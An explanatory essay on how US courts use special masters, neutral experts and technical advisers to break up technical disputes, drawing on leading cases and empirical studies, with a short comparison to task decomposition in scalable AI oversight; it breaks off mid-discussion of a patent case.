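# Special masters and court-appointed technical advisers: how courts break complex disputes into parts, compared with task decomposition in AI oversight

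## Why judges hand technical questions to outsiders

In the United States, a judge deciding a dispute about chemistry, software or epidemiology can ask an outsider to handle the technical part. A patent lawyer might recommend how to interpret the disputed words of a patent, or a group of scientists might report on whether a drug can cause a disease. The judge or a jury still decides the case, helped by a *delegated finding*, an answer to part of the dispute that somebody else produced. Lawyers have argued for more than a century about how courts should get this kind of help, and judges still seldom ask for it.

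### Two experts and a judge who cannot choose between them

Technical knowledge normally reaches an American court through the parties. Each side finds and pays its own expert witness, and the other side's lawyers cross-examine that witness in front of the judge or jury. This works poorly when two well-qualified experts contradict each other on a point that the judge or jury doesn't know enough to assess. In *Counsel Courts Keep*, a guide to neutral experts in patent cases, Hartman and Krevans (2013) compare this to hearing two people argue in a foreign language and having to say which one reasons better.

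A layperson in that position tends to rely on credibility, meaning how honest and competent each witness seems. Saks (2023) calls this "more of an illusion than a solution", because a listener would need the same knowledge to check the expert that the court wants the expert to provide. Saks also does not think the judge, who is supposed to screen out unsound testimony before the jury hears it, is obviously better placed.

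Saks credits the best-known statement of this dilemma to Learned Hand, who later became one of the most admired American judges. In a 1901 *Harvard Law Review* article, Hand took it for granted that the law should use expert knowledge wherever it helps to settle disputes, and wrote that "the only question is as to how it can do so best." He added that calling experts as witnesses was the newest method. Courts had once picked jurors who knew the trade or subject in dispute, or had called in skilled people to advise the court, which could ignore their advice. By 1901 both practices survived mainly in theory. *Expertise on Trial* (2018) opens with a passage Hand wrote ten years later, still complaining that nobody knew how long courts would "blunder along" without impartial scientific help.

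Even when a jury will decide the facts, the judge must make several findings before an expert whom the other side has challenged may give an opinion. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) lists them: the witness is qualified, the witness's specialised knowledge will help whoever decides the facts, and the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods. Most judges have no scientific training. In *Science in the Courtroom*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Stephen Breyer, then a Supreme Court justice, described judges as generalists whose main concern is usually to reach a decision fairly and in good time. Two qualified experts with respectable data can also both pass this screening and still disagree.

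Based on an appeals court decision, Willging's *Court-Appointed Experts* (1986) suggests as a rule of thumb that a trial judge should consider appointing a neutral expert when there is "extreme variation" between the parties' experts. The judge may still refuse, and one court did so because it thought more experts would only add more disagreement.

Willging, Hooper and colleagues interviewed judges, lawyers and appointees from 33 cases for *Special Masters' Incidence and Activity* (2000), a study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. One judge had to decide whether a company could have written a program without using a rival's confidential source code, and appointed an expert because "I don't have the requisite understanding of source codes needed to make this determination." Another judge had found that once a specialist settles a technical question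 at the start of a case, the rest sometimes "unravels by itself."

Judges also made appointments for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Some wanted help managing lawyers who fought over every document, and others needed someone to work through the accounts. Few judges mentioned freeing up their own time, though lawyers in the same study were more likely to suspect that motive. Half of the appointees who worked on pretrial or trial matters said that a magistrate judge, a judicial officer on the public payroll who assists the district judge, could have done everything they did. Most of those who said so were magistrate judges themselves. The other half thought their work needed technical expertise that most magistrate judges lack. An appointment therefore does not by itself show that a judge lacked the knowledge to handle the case. The researchers picked the cases to illustrate particular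 issues, so the interviews do not show how common each motive is.

### The forms that outside help takes

A *special master* is someone a court appoints to hold hearings, make findings or recommend rulings on part of a case. Federal judges appoint them under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The judge defines the job in an *order of reference*, which must state what the master may do, what record the master must keep and how the judge will review the result. The order must also say when the master may have *ex parte communication*, which is contact with the judge or with one party while the other parties are absent. Special masters come closest to being substitute judges, and nearly all are lawyers.

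A *court-appointed expert* is a neutral witness whom the judge names under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The parties may question the expert under oath before trial (a deposition) and cross-examine the expert in court.

A *technical adviser* explains technical matters to the judge, often in private, and gives no evidence. No federal rule covers the role. Hartman and Krevans quote a 1988 appeals court opinion that describes the adviser as a "sounding board" who helps the judge learn the jargon and think the problem through.

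The other two forms are groups of experts. A *technical committee* is a standing group that a court sets up in its judgment to help carry out and monitor technical remedies, for instance after an antitrust case. A *science panel* consists of neutral scientists who answer one scientific question that many lawsuits share.

| Form of help | Who appoints | Can the parties question the person? | What comes back | Who decides |
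|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special master | The judge, with or without the parties' consent | They argue before the master and may object to the result | Orders, or a report with findings or recommendations | The judge, after hearing objections |
| Court-appointed expert | The judge, often from the parties' nominations | Yes, in a deposition and at trial | Findings and testimony | The judge or jury, who may disagree with the expert |
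| Technical adviser | The judge | Usually not | Explanation, often unrecorded | The judge |
| Technical committee | The court, on terms that the judgment sets | Depends on the judgment | Monitoring and technical advice | The judge, if a dispute returns to court |
| Science panel | The judge, or the parties through a settlement | Yes under Rule 706; otherwise it depends on the agreement | A report on the shared question | The judge or jury in each case, unless a settlement makes the report binding |

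The standard of review determines how much the judge defers to the outsider's answer. In *de novo review*, the judge decides the question without deferring to the earlier answer. In *clear-error review*, the judge leaves a finding in place unless firmly convinced that it is mistaken. When a party objects to a special master's findings of fact or conclusions of law, Rule 53 makes de novo review the default, though the parties can agree to weaker review of the factual findings.

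Hartman and Krevans are not sure that de novo review is a complete safeguard. They worry that it will sometimes be less searching than the parties are entitled to, because a judge who appointed a master to deal with unfamiliar technology has to review the master's report with much the same unfamiliarity. The problem is worse with a technical adviser, because a judge can spot a law clerk's bad legal advice from experience but has no comparable experience of semiconductors, and no opposing lawyer is in the room to object.

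### How often judges do it

The broadest count, now old, comes from Willging and colleagues, who searched the dockets (the running lists of filings and orders) of 445,729 federal cases that ended in fiscal years 1997 and 1998. They looked for terms such as "special master", "court-appointed expert" and "referee", then examined a random sample of the hits. They estimated that judges or parties formally considered an appointment in 0.27% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.23% to 0.32%. Judges went ahead in about 60% of those, or fewer than two cases in a thousand. These figures cover court-appointed experts as well as masters. Expert witnesses under Rule 706 made up a small fraction of the total and were appointed in an estimated less than one case in 10,000.

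Formal consideration was more common in more technical fields. The rate was 2.1% in patent cases, but this rests on eight sampled cases and the interval runs from 0.9% to 4.0%. The rate was 2.4% in environmental cases and 2.7% in cases about injuries from aircraft accidents, based on even fewer cases. The samples are too small to rank these fields. They do show that the patent rate was well above the general rate, although almost nobody raised the possibility on the record even in patent cases.

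*A Study of the Role and Impact of Special Masters* (Kesan and Ball, 2009) examined 5,550 patent cases that ended in 2005 and 2006 and found the words "special master" in the dockets of 116, about 2%. In 27 of those the judge never appointed anyone, and in a few more the case settled early or the docket shows no work by a master. A master did some work in the remaining 85, about 1.5% of all the cases. Fifteen of the 85 involved one plaintiff suing a series of defendants in the same district with the same master, so there were fewer separate assignments than cases. The 2% figure is only loosely comparable with the 2.1% from the 1990s (which the study misreports as 2.7%, the aircraft figure) because the two studies used different search terms, but nothing here suggests a sharp rise in the use of special masters.

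Most federal judges rarely use special masters, but the practice is fairly routine in some of the biggest disputes they handle. In *multidistrict litigation*, a panel of judges sends related federal cases from around the country to one judge for everything before trial. Hanks (2015), in *Searching from Within*, examined 101 such proceedings that closed in 2011 and 2012, excluding intellectual property, and found at least one special master in 20 of them. Magistrate judges took part in 54. The 20% rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.2% for ordinary cases, because a single proceeding can contain thousands of lawsuits.

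Hanks also found that only one of these masters, an accountant, had advanced technical or scientific training. The others were lawyers with experience in a type of case or a stage of litigation. In half of the proceedings that used a master without a magistrate judge, the master managed complex discovery, the stage at which the parties obtain documents and testimony from each other. So a high rate of appointment in mass torts is poor evidence that judges are handing scientific questions to outsiders.

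In 2019 the American Bar Association urged judges to appoint masters early and regularly in multidistrict litigation, although the official notes to Rule 53 describe an appointment as the exception. Burch and Williams (2021), in *Judicial Adjuncts in Multidistrict Litigation*, studied 92 product-liability proceedings that courts centralised between 2004 and 2017. They counted every kind of helper, from magistrate judges to claims administrators, and concluded that judges were appointing them no more often than in earlier years. For the rate across all civil cases, they cite nothing more recent than the 2000 study.

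All of these counts probably miss some appointments. Willging and colleagues warned that some judges appoint settlement masters without making any docket entry. Their search terms also did not include "technical adviser", so the 2000 figures provide the least information about technical advisers, the one role that works mostly out of the parties' sight.

It is not entirely clear why so few judges ask for neutral help. Willging's 1986 review found 37 cases in the legal databases in which a court had appointed a Rule 706 expert or discussed doing so at length, and a later survey found that only a fifth of federal judges had ever appointed one. Willging listed the usual explanations. Lawyers may see a neutral expert as an intrusion on their control of the case or on the right to a jury, the parties may face extra cost and delay, and neutral experts are hard to find in small fields. A judge may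 also not see the need until the trial is under way, when it is too late for the expert to prepare. These explanations are plausible, but nobody had tested them when Willging wrote.

### The same difficulty in overseeing AI

AI developers face a similar problem. A system such as a chatbot learns partly from human judgement. People rate what it produces, and its developers use the ratings to adjust it towards work that people rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. But when the system writes a program too long for anyone to read, or an argument in a field the rater does not know, the rater may reward work that merely looks right. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people judge AI work they could not reliably evaluate unaided.

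One of these methods is *recursive task decomposition*. It splits a task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones, until a person or a machine can do or check each piece, and then combines the answers. Suppose someone has to judge an AI system's summary of a very long book but has no time to read it. Helpers can check a short summary of each chapter against the chapter itself. The person in charge then reads the chapter summaries and checks whether the overall summary follows from them. The helpers may also be AI systems, as in several of the methods researchers have tried.

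A judge who adopts a master's reading of a patent is in much the same position as someone judging a book from chapter summaries. Neither can check the whole, so both rely on answers to parts while keeping the final decision. Their decision can be wrong if one of those answers contains an error they can't detect. It can also be wrong when every answer is right, if whoever divided the problem left something out.

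Courts have long divided disputes into parts, so there is a record to examine, but it is hard to interpret because a court rarely learns afterwards what the true answer was. Kesan and Ball had to measure accuracy by how often the appeals court reversed a decision, and they put the word "accurate" in quotation marks. A reversal shows that a higher court disagreed, but it doesn't establish whether the master understood the technology, and the appeals judges may be no better equipped to say.

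## Dividing the case: what a judge may hand over and what must stay with the court

A judge who wants outside help must first decide which question to hand over. This is easy when the parties agree on nearly everything except a long computation. In other cases, the technical and legal questions are so entangled that the judge has to issue a separate ruling to divide them.

### From question to order

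To appoint a special master, a federal judge first identifies work that the court cannot or should not do alone. The judge then tells the parties about the plan and gives them a chance to object, and any party may suggest candidates. *Rule 53. Masters*, in the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, bars anyone whose relationship to the parties, lawyers, case or court would disqualify a judge. After choosing someone, the judge issues the order of reference.

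The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in *28 USC Appendix Rule 53*, require the order to direct the master to proceed "with all reasonable diligence" and to state five things:

1. The master's duties, including any power to investigate or enforce, and any limits on the master's authority. This item does the actual dividing. If it is vague, the master can drift from one part of the case into the rest, and it becomes hard to say whether an answer falls within the assignment.
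2. When, if ever, the master may have ex parte communication. A master who is trying to broker a settlement may need private conversations, but a party cannot correct a mistake that it never hears about.
3. Which materials the master must keep and file as the record. Without a record, the judge has only the master's conclusions to review.
4. The time limits, the procedures, and the standards for reviewing what the master produces. The parties then know how much the judge will defer before anyone knows whom deference would help.
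5. How the court will set the master's pay. The parties usually bear the cost, and the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure tell the judge to divide it according to the size of the dispute, what each party can afford, and whether one party is more responsible for the need for a master.

A judge must give notice before appointing a master. The lack of notice was one of the problems with an appointment in a dispute with Microsoft, the last of the three cases below.

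### An auditor for a coal account

The first of the leading cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte Peterson* (1920), was a dispute over coal accounts and raised no scientific questions. The receiver of a coal company was suing a customer for $21,014.43. The receiver's account had 298 items, and the customer answered with an account of 402 items from 123 deliveries over eleven months. Most of the deliveries involved claims for penalties, commissions or discounts. Judge Augustus Hand did not think a jury could consider all this intelligently without preparation, so he appointed an auditor, over the receiver's objection, to go through the books, hear witnesses and write a report.

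The auditor had to separate the items the parties agreed on from those they disputed, and then give his opinion on each disputed item. The receiver argued that this violated the Seventh Amendment, which preserves the right to a jury trial in civil cases of this kind.

The Supreme Court disagreed, with three justices dissenting. Justice Brandeis compared the sorting to pleading, the exchange of written claims and denials that already narrows a case before trial. The auditor's opinions raised a more difficult question. Brandeis assumed that the jury would receive them as *prima facie* evidence, which is enough to prove a point if nobody rebuts it. But the parties could still call and cross-examine witnesses as if there were no report, and the jury would make the final findings. He quoted an early chief justice, John Marshall, on auditors: "They do not decree, but prepare materials on which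 a decree may be made."

Brandeis also expected the hearing itself to be useful, because parties often drop contentions or clear up misunderstandings when they have to go through the facts in detail. No officer with these powers had assisted juries in England, or apparently in the colonies, before the Constitution, and he traced the job to an 1818 Massachusetts statute. Without a long tradition to support it, the decision depends on the claim that the jury was still free to decide. The jury was formally free, but I would guess that few jurors would rework several hundred coal invoices after an official had done so.

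### Two antitrust cases and a full calendar

Judge La Buy tried to hand over much more in two Chicago antitrust cases about shoe repair supplies, which led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *La Buy v. Howes Leather Co* (1957). In the larger case, 87 repair shops accused manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers of fixing prices. La Buy had already spent years on preliminary motions, and when the plaintiffs estimated that the trial would take six weeks, he said he did not know when he could fit it in. He asked whether the parties would agree to a master, and they ignored the question. The next day he referred both cases anyway, to a practising lawyer who was to hear the evidence and report findings of fact and conclusions of law. Every party objected to the referral.

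Judge La Buy defended referring everything to a master by citing court congestion, the complexity of the case and the length of the trial. The Supreme Court rejected all three reasons and called the reference "little less than an abdication of the judicial function." Congestion was so common that accepting it as a reason would make references the rule. Most antitrust cases were complex, and the Court thought complexity was a reason to have an experienced trial judge instead of a temporary substitute. The length of the trial was not exceptional either. The Court did accept that a master might work out each plaintiff's damages, but only after the judge had decided whether the defendants were liable.

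Four justices dissented, but they did not defend the reference. Justice Brennan argued that even if La Buy had made a mistake, the parties should have waited until the end of the case to appeal. The majority doubted that a master would save time. In a footnote, it quoted Chief Justice Vanderbilt of New Jersey, who thought there was no better way to stall a case than to send it to a busy lawyer.

La Buy's reasons and the Court's answers had little to do with technical knowledge. He knew the cases well and had long experience of antitrust law, and the Court thought he could finish them faster than anyone else. A judge facing unfamiliar technology might still have a better excuse.

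### Microsoft and the "vice-judge"

The government made that argument forty years later. Microsoft had ended an earlier antitrust suit by agreeing to a *consent decree*, a settlement that a court can enforce. It promised not to make computer manufacturers license another product to get Windows, but it kept the right to develop "integrated products". In 1997 the Justice Department claimed Microsoft was breaking the promise by making manufacturers take its web browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows 95.

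Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found the decree too ambiguous to hold Microsoft in contempt. He banned the practice while the case continued and appointed Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, as special master. Lessig was to oversee discovery and propose findings of fact and conclusions of law. Microsoft (1997) objected that the parties should have been able to examine candidates for bias before the appointment, and cited some of Lessig's writings.

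The appeals court halted Lessig's work on 2 February 1998, as Microsoft (1998) announced that day, and cancelled the appointment in June. The two opinions come from Williams and Wald (1998), in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*, with Judge Williams writing for the court. He dealt with three defences of the appointment:

- The government compared Lessig to the masters who supervise compliance with court orders. Williams answered that nobody had yet settled what the decree required, so Lessig would be determining the parties' rights.
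- The government also relied on technical complexity and the need for speed. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in a brief that a lawyer who knew both law and technology was a suitable choice, and that a purely technical expert would be no use for supervising fast, complicated discovery. Williams replied that the decree was "in plain English". It was unclear because nobody was sure what the parties had meant by it, which is a common problem with contracts.
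- Finally, the government argued that Jackson had implicitly kept the power to review everything de novo. Williams could not find this in the order. He also thought it would not have helped, because the rule at the time told judges in nonjury cases to accept a master's factual findings unless they were clearly erroneous.

Williams concluded that, without the parties' consent, a judge in a nonjury case could refer only peripheral matters such as discovery and remedies. If the case did involve difficult technology, he preferred a court-appointed expert, whom both sides could cross-examine, to the "unnoticed deputization of a vice-judge." The court did not decide whether Lessig was biased.

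The answer about complexity is less convincing than it first appears. Williams read the decree as letting Microsoft combine products if doing so offered some plausible benefit that manufacturers or users could not get by combining the products themselves. He chose this deferential test partly because he thought courts were "ill equipped to evaluate the benefits of high-tech product design." On that reading, a software expert has little to do. Judge Wald agreed with cancelling the appointment but would have left room for a more demanding test, which weighed the benefits of integration against evidence of two separate markets. She thought experts and consumer surveys could help judges apply it.

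So the judges had to interpret the decree before anyone could say how much technical work the case involved, and Jackson had sent that interpretation to Lessig. Lessig had already written in a January 1998 letter that he thought the decree barred Microsoft from tying products together by contract but not through technology. The letter became part of the appeal record, and Wald called its reading "quite plausible".

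### Why the decision has to stay with the court

Taken together, the cases let a judge delegate parts of a dispute but not the final decision. Keeping the decision must involve more than signing the judgment, since La Buy and Jackson would both have done that. Outsiders may also do more than sort and count, since the coal auditor in *Peterson* gave opinions on disputed items. The more important difference between the cases seems to be what was left for the judge or jury to decide. The jury in *Peterson* could still hear all the evidence itself, whereas Jackson would have received a report covering every issue and been required by rule to accept most of its factual findings.

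The strongest reason for the limit is that the parties are entitled to a judge, even if a master would be more likely to be right. Article III of the Constitution gives federal judicial power to judges with life tenure. Someone who goes to federal court has not agreed to let a professor or a practising lawyer decide the case instead, which is why consent makes such a difference.

The argument from experience in *La Buy* is weaker in technical cases, where a trial judge's experience is less useful. A judge who follows the Court's advice and keeps a complex case may therefore have to decide a question that an outsider could answer better. Appointing a neutral expert partly solves this problem, because the expert supplies the knowledge while the judge or jury still hears the evidence.

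The limit also does not fully deal with a part that settles the whole case. If everything depends on one disputed term, whoever interprets it more or less decides the case, however narrow the order of reference looks. Williams recognised a version of this problem when he noted that masters may not decide pretrial motions that would dispose of a case.

### The grounds for appointment since 2003

The Civil Rules Advisory Committee, which drafts changes to the federal civil rules, described its revision of Rule 53 as a complete rewrite. The new version took effect on 1 December 2003, under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2003). Unless a statute provides otherwise, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now let a judge appoint a master only to:

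- perform duties that the parties consent to;
- hold trial proceedings and make or recommend findings of fact on issues that a jury will not decide, if there is "some exceptional condition", an accounting to perform or a difficult computation of damages;
- handle matters before or after trial that no available district judge or magistrate judge in the district can address effectively and in good time.

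The second ground preserves most of the older law. The Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals, an association for people who do this work, traces the "exceptional condition" requirement to rules from 1912. Nobody has defined it very precisely. According to a passage in the Seventh Circuit's *Howes Leather Co. v. La Buy*, which the Supreme Court later upheld, neither statute nor rule gave any criteria, so judges might well disagree.

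The third ground is more generous. A crowded calendar did not justify La Buy's references, but a judge who is too busy to deal with a discovery dispute promptly might now satisfy the rule. The committee's official note still describes appointments as the exception, but a commentator published by the Colorado Judicial Branch "struggles to find" that restriction in the rule itself for masters who work outside trials. The Academy reads the 2003 revision as recognition that courts had come to use masters much more widely.

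The revision also changed the law behind two of the cases above. Because the second ground excludes jury issues, a judge who wanted to appoint the coal auditor today over a party's objection would probably have to argue that sorting out the accounts is a pretrial matter. De novo review is now the default, so Williams's point about mandatory deference no longer applies in the same way, but his objection to handing over the central questions of liability does not depend on that point.

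Some of the terms are changing too. The Academy of Court-Appointed Neutrals' *ACAN Benchbook* (2023) uses "neutral" in some places where another Academy edition uses "master". This is the Academy's own usage and does not affect what a judge may delegate.

### A worked example: *Computer Associates v. Altai*

In a software copyright case from the early 1990s, the judge used the kind of expert that Williams recommended. Computer Associates and Altai both sold programs that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframe computers. The Computer Associates program included a component called ADAPTER, which let it run on different operating systems. A programmer took the ADAPTER source code with him when he moved to Altai, and copied from it to write about 30% of a similar component called OSCAR.

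Altai's managers learned of this when Computer Associates sued in 1988. They locked the ADAPTER code away and had eight other programmers rewrite OSCAR. Altai admitted that the first version infringed, so the difficult question was whether the rewritten version was still too similar. Pratt (1991) decided this without a jury in *Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc*. He expected a lot of technical evidence, so he appointed Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as an expert for the court.

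Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself. In 1986 another appeals court had applied this rule to software in *Whelan*. The court treated a program's overall purpose as its idea, and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. The protected part included the program's "structure, sequence, and organization".

Davis thought this made no technical sense. A program is made of smaller programs, which are often made of smaller ones still, and each has at least one idea of its own. A program is also both a text people write and a process a computer carries out. The order of the routines in the text may have nothing to do with the order in which they run, so "structure" can mean two different things. Pratt agreed that the *Whelan* test was inadequate.

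Pratt turned to law for a replacement. Learned Hand had written in 1930 that one can describe a work in increasingly general terms until the description becomes too general for copyright to protect. Pratt listed five levels of generality for software: the object code (the ones and zeros the computer reads), the source code, the lists of information that pass between parts of the program, the services the program needs from the operating system, and the general outline.

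The appeals court affirmed the judgment in 1992 and developed this approach into three steps: abstraction, filtration and comparison. Each step involves some technical work and a legal judgment.

| Step | What happens | What an expert can supply | What the court must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Describe the program at several levels, from code to overall purpose | What the parts are and how they fit together | Where protectable expression gives way to ideas |
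| Filtration | Remove what copyright does not protect, such as elements that efficiency or industry demands dictate and material in the public domain | Whether programmers had a real choice, and what is standard practice | Whether the reason for removing an element counts in law |
| Comparison | Compare what is left with the other program | Which parts match, and how important they are to the program | Whether the similarity is enough to infringe |

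The boundary between the expert's role and the court's is probably hardest to maintain during filtration. An element can be removed because it follows "widely accepted programming practices", a criterion that Greenspun, in an article on his website, predicts will give lawyers and experts plenty to argue about. An expert can say how many programmers follow a practice, but the court has to decide whether that makes it widely accepted.

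Greenspun also thinks that a layperson should be able to do the comparison if an expert has properly explained the technology and the levels of abstraction. That seems right, but the layperson then relies heavily on the earlier steps. If the expert removed something after wrongly classifying it as standard practice, the layperson won't be able to compare it.

Davis's evidence had already crossed from technical questions into legal ones at trial. His criticism of *Whelan* was technical, but it helped to defeat a legal test. This was arguably a proper job for an expert, since the test depended on a mistaken picture of how programs work. His evidence on copyright registration is harder to defend as purely technical. Computer Associates had registered the whole scheduling program but not ADAPTER separately, and Altai argued that the registration did not cover ADAPTER. Pratt gave legal reasons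 of his own, but he also relied partly on Davis's view that it would make no sense to protect a program without its sub-programs. That view drew on technical knowledge of how programs fit together, but Pratt used it to help decide what a registration covers, which is a legal question.

Elsewhere in the opinion, Pratt took a technical point further than Davis had. He reasoned that if a program has behaviour as well as text, copyright might not protect the behaviour at all, because the law excludes processes, systems and methods of operation. He could decide the case on the text alone, so he left the question open.

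Computer Associates won $364,444 for the first version of OSCAR, but Pratt found that the rewritten version did not infringe. Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, upheld both results and described Davis as "fully credited" by the trial court. Butler (1992), in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright*, argued that the appeals court had failed to set out a coherent doctrine and had played down a tension in copyright law. Davis could explain how programmers build software but could not settle how much of their work the law ought to protect.

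## Patent cases: masters, neutral experts and private advisers

In *Altai*, the judge and his expert had to work out the boundary between their jobs during the case. Patent law sets much of that boundary in advance. A patent ends with numbered sentences called *claims*, which define what its owner can stop other people from making, using or selling. A court first decides what the disputed words in the claims mean, a step called *claim construction*. A jury, or a judge sitting without one, then compares the claims with the allegedly infringing product.

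### Why patent disputes divide well

Gajarsa (2002) sets out these two steps in *TechSearch, L.L.C. v. Intel Corp*, an opinion for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country. The first step is a question of law, which the judge decides, and the second is a question of fact. Sending the first step to a special master therefore takes nothing away from a jury, which avoids the constitutional objection that the receiver raised in the coal case.

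Each claim also breaks into smaller parts, called elements. A product infringes a claim only if it contains every element or a substantial equivalent, so the defendant can defeat the claim by showing that one is missing. TechSearch owned a patent on a processor that imitates a different processor by adding bits to its own instructions. The company said that Intel's P6 chips did this when they ran instructions from earlier Intel chips. But the P6 handled old and new instructions in the same format and added nothing to either. This defeated two of the three main claims, regardless of what the rest of their wording meant.

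So an answer of no on one element can end a case. If the answer is yes, the court still needs answers about all the others, and a mistake about any of them can change the result.

The two steps are not fully separate in practice. The lawyers already know what the product looks like when they argue about the words, so each side proposes the meaning that will help it win the second step. Their choice is limited because the same meaning applies when the defendant argues that the patent is invalid. A broad reading covers more products, but it also covers more old technology, and a patent is invalid if it covers something that already existed.

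Claim construction is also hard to get right. *Judging Patents* (Kumar, 2021) cites a 2001 study in which Kimberly Moore found a 33% reversal rate for trial judges' claim constructions and concluded that judges could not yet construe claims accurately enough. Judges usually do this without neutral help. The parties' experts give the judge tutorials on the technology and write competing reports, and then both sides argue at a *Markman hearing*, named after the 1990s case that made claim construction a matter for judges.

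### One disputed term, from briefs to ruling

This invented case is much simpler than any real case that would need a master. A patent claims "a drinking cup, a lid, and a flexible hinge joining the lid to the cup". A rival company sells a cup whose lid turns on a steel pin. Both sides agree that the rival's product has a cup and a lid, so the dispute is about "flexible hinge". The judge appoints a patent lawyer with an engineering degree as special master. In the order of reference, the judge asks only for a recommended meaning of those two words.

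In their briefs, the patent owner argues that a flexible hinge is any joint that lets the lid swing freely, and the rival argues that it is a strip of rubber. Both start with the patent. Its drawings show a one-piece rubber strip, and its text describes a hinge that "bends without cracking". The rival has also found a letter in the Patent Office's file, in which the inventor explained that an older cup was different because its hinge had separate moving parts.

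At the hearing, the master questions an engineer from each side. Both accept that engineers call a part flexible when the part itself bends, and that plastic would work as well as rubber. In the report, the master recommends defining the term as "a one-piece hinge that turns because its own material bends" and gives reasons for each part of the definition. The master files the report with the briefs, the exhibits and a transcript.

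Both sides object. The owner says that the master narrowed the claim by adding a detail from the drawings. The rival still wants the claim limited to rubber. The judge reviews the recommendation de novo and agrees with the owner that "one-piece" came only from the drawings. The judge deletes that term, adopts the rest and rejects the rival's objection. A steel pin does not bend, so the rival's cup does not literally have a flexible hinge. The owner can still argue that the pin is an equivalent, but that question belongs to the second step.

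The judge in this example can check the master's work by reading a short patent and a letter. Checking would be much harder if the term were "condition code calculation means", a phrase from the TechSearch patent. A reasoned report still helps then, because it shows the losing side which statement its expert can attack. On appeal, the Federal Circuit may read the claim afresh, but since the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Teva v. Sandoz* it has deferred to the trial judge on disputed background facts, such as what engineers understood a word to mean.

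### What patent masters did in 85 cases

The best evidence on patent masters comes from Kesan and Ball, who analysed the 116 cases in which Federal Judicial Center staff had found the phrase "special master" on the docket. A master did some work in 85 of them. Masters worked on claim construction in 34 of the 85 and on discovery in 27. Infringement came up in 10 cases and validity in 7, mostly when a party asked the judge to decide without a trial. Masters wrote reports or recommendations in 59 cases, 29 of which concerned claim construction, and presided over 23 Markman hearings.

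Kesan and Ball identified 44 of these masters. All but one were lawyers, and the average master had left law school about thirty years before the case began. At least 34 had an undergraduate degree in a technical subject, and 25 listed patent law as a speciality. They had far more technical backgrounds than the masters in multidistrict litigation. Patent judges seem to choose masters for their expertise, but that expertise is mainly in patent law. A chemistry degree from thirty years earlier may not help much with a dispute about microprocessors.

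The study also checked 56 appointment orders against the five things that Rule 53 requires them to state.

| What the order must state | Orders that stated it, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| The master's duties | 56 (100%) |
| The basis for the master's pay | 47 (84%) |
| When the master may have ex parte communication | 38 (68%) |
| How the judge will review the work | 22 (39%) |
| What record the master must keep | 15 (27%) |

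Judges were careful about dividing the work and paying for it, but much less careful about arranging to check it. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because some of the cases began well before the 2003 rewrite of Rule 53, so some of the orders may predate its requirements. Omitting the standard of review also does limited harm now that the rule makes de novo review the default, but no default makes up for a missing record.

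The orders described the work fairly accurately. Only three left out something the master later appeared to do, although about 15% included a broad instruction to handle whatever else proved necessary. The main exception was the group of fifteen related cases with a single plaintiff, in which the master advised on unspecified "technical issues".

### What happened to their reports

In the 28 cases where the docket records the outcome, judges adopted 22 of the masters' reports unchanged, modified 5 and rejected 1. Kesan and Ball conclude that courts "nearly always" adopt masters' reports. But masters wrote reports in 59 cases, so the outcome is unknown in more than half. Some of those cases may have settled because the report showed one side that it was going to lose, which would make the master look more useful, but this can't be confirmed from the study.

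The adoption rate is also weak evidence of whether the reports were correct, because judges would adopt most reports either if the masters were excellent or if the judges could not spot the masters' mistakes.

Kesan and Ball used appeals to assess accuracy. They compared cases that had masters with other patent cases, including a group that had lasted more than 1,000 days.

| | Cases with a master | All patent cases | Patent cases over 1,000 days |
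|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with an appeal | 8 of 83 (10%) | about 10% | about 20% |
| Appeals that led to at least a partial reversal | 3 of 8 (38%) | about 40% | about 40% |
| All cases in which the appeals court reversed | 3 of 83 (3.6%) | about 4%, multiplying the two rows above | 183 of 1,560 (11.7%) |
| Cases in which the appeals court reviewed claim construction | 1 of 34 (2.9%) | 1.4% | 5% |

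(The study moves from 85 cases to 83 at this point without explaining why.)

The difference between 3.6% and 11.7% is statistically significant at the 1% level, and Kesan and Ball suggest that masters may have reduced reversals in complex cases. There are several reasons to doubt this.

Most importantly, every case in the comparison group lasted more than 1,000 days, while half of the cases with special masters lasted less than 980. Parties appeal long cases about twice as often, so a group with many shorter cases should have fewer reversals anyway. The cases with masters had about the same reversal rate as patent cases in general.

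The 11.7% reversal rate also doesn't fit the study's other figures. If parties appealed 20% of the long cases and 40% of those appeals succeeded, the rate should be about 8%. The fifteen related cases also count as fifteen separate successes if no appeal succeeded in any of them.

A more direct test would look only at appeals about something the master had worked on. The appeals court found the trial court's ruling at least partly wrong in two of the three such appeals, but Kesan and Ball could not tell how much of the error came from the master. Only one claim construction that a master had worked on reached a ruling on appeal. The Federal Circuit found it partly in error, but a single case is no more informative than the 3.6% figure.

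The study also cannot show whether masters save time. Cases in the sample lasted 1,321 days on average, against 444 for patent cases generally, but they were already going badly when judges brought masters in. Half had been running for at least 475 days by then, longer than the average patent case takes from start to finish. Over a quarter of the cases in the sample ended in a judgment, compared with about 12% of patent cases generally, so the parties also found it hard to settle. Kesan and Ball say they cannot establish causation, and nobody can know how long these cases would have taken without a master.

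### A neutral expert in front of a jury

A judge can take a week to read a master's report on claim construction, while a court-appointed expert may have to persuade a jury in an afternoon. The leading patent example is *Monolithic Power Systems v. O2 Micro*, which the Federal Circuit decided in 2009. O2 Micro owned the patent, and *No Abuse of Discretion When an Appointed Neutral Expert Testifies* (2009) explains that Monolithic had sought a court declaration in its own favour.

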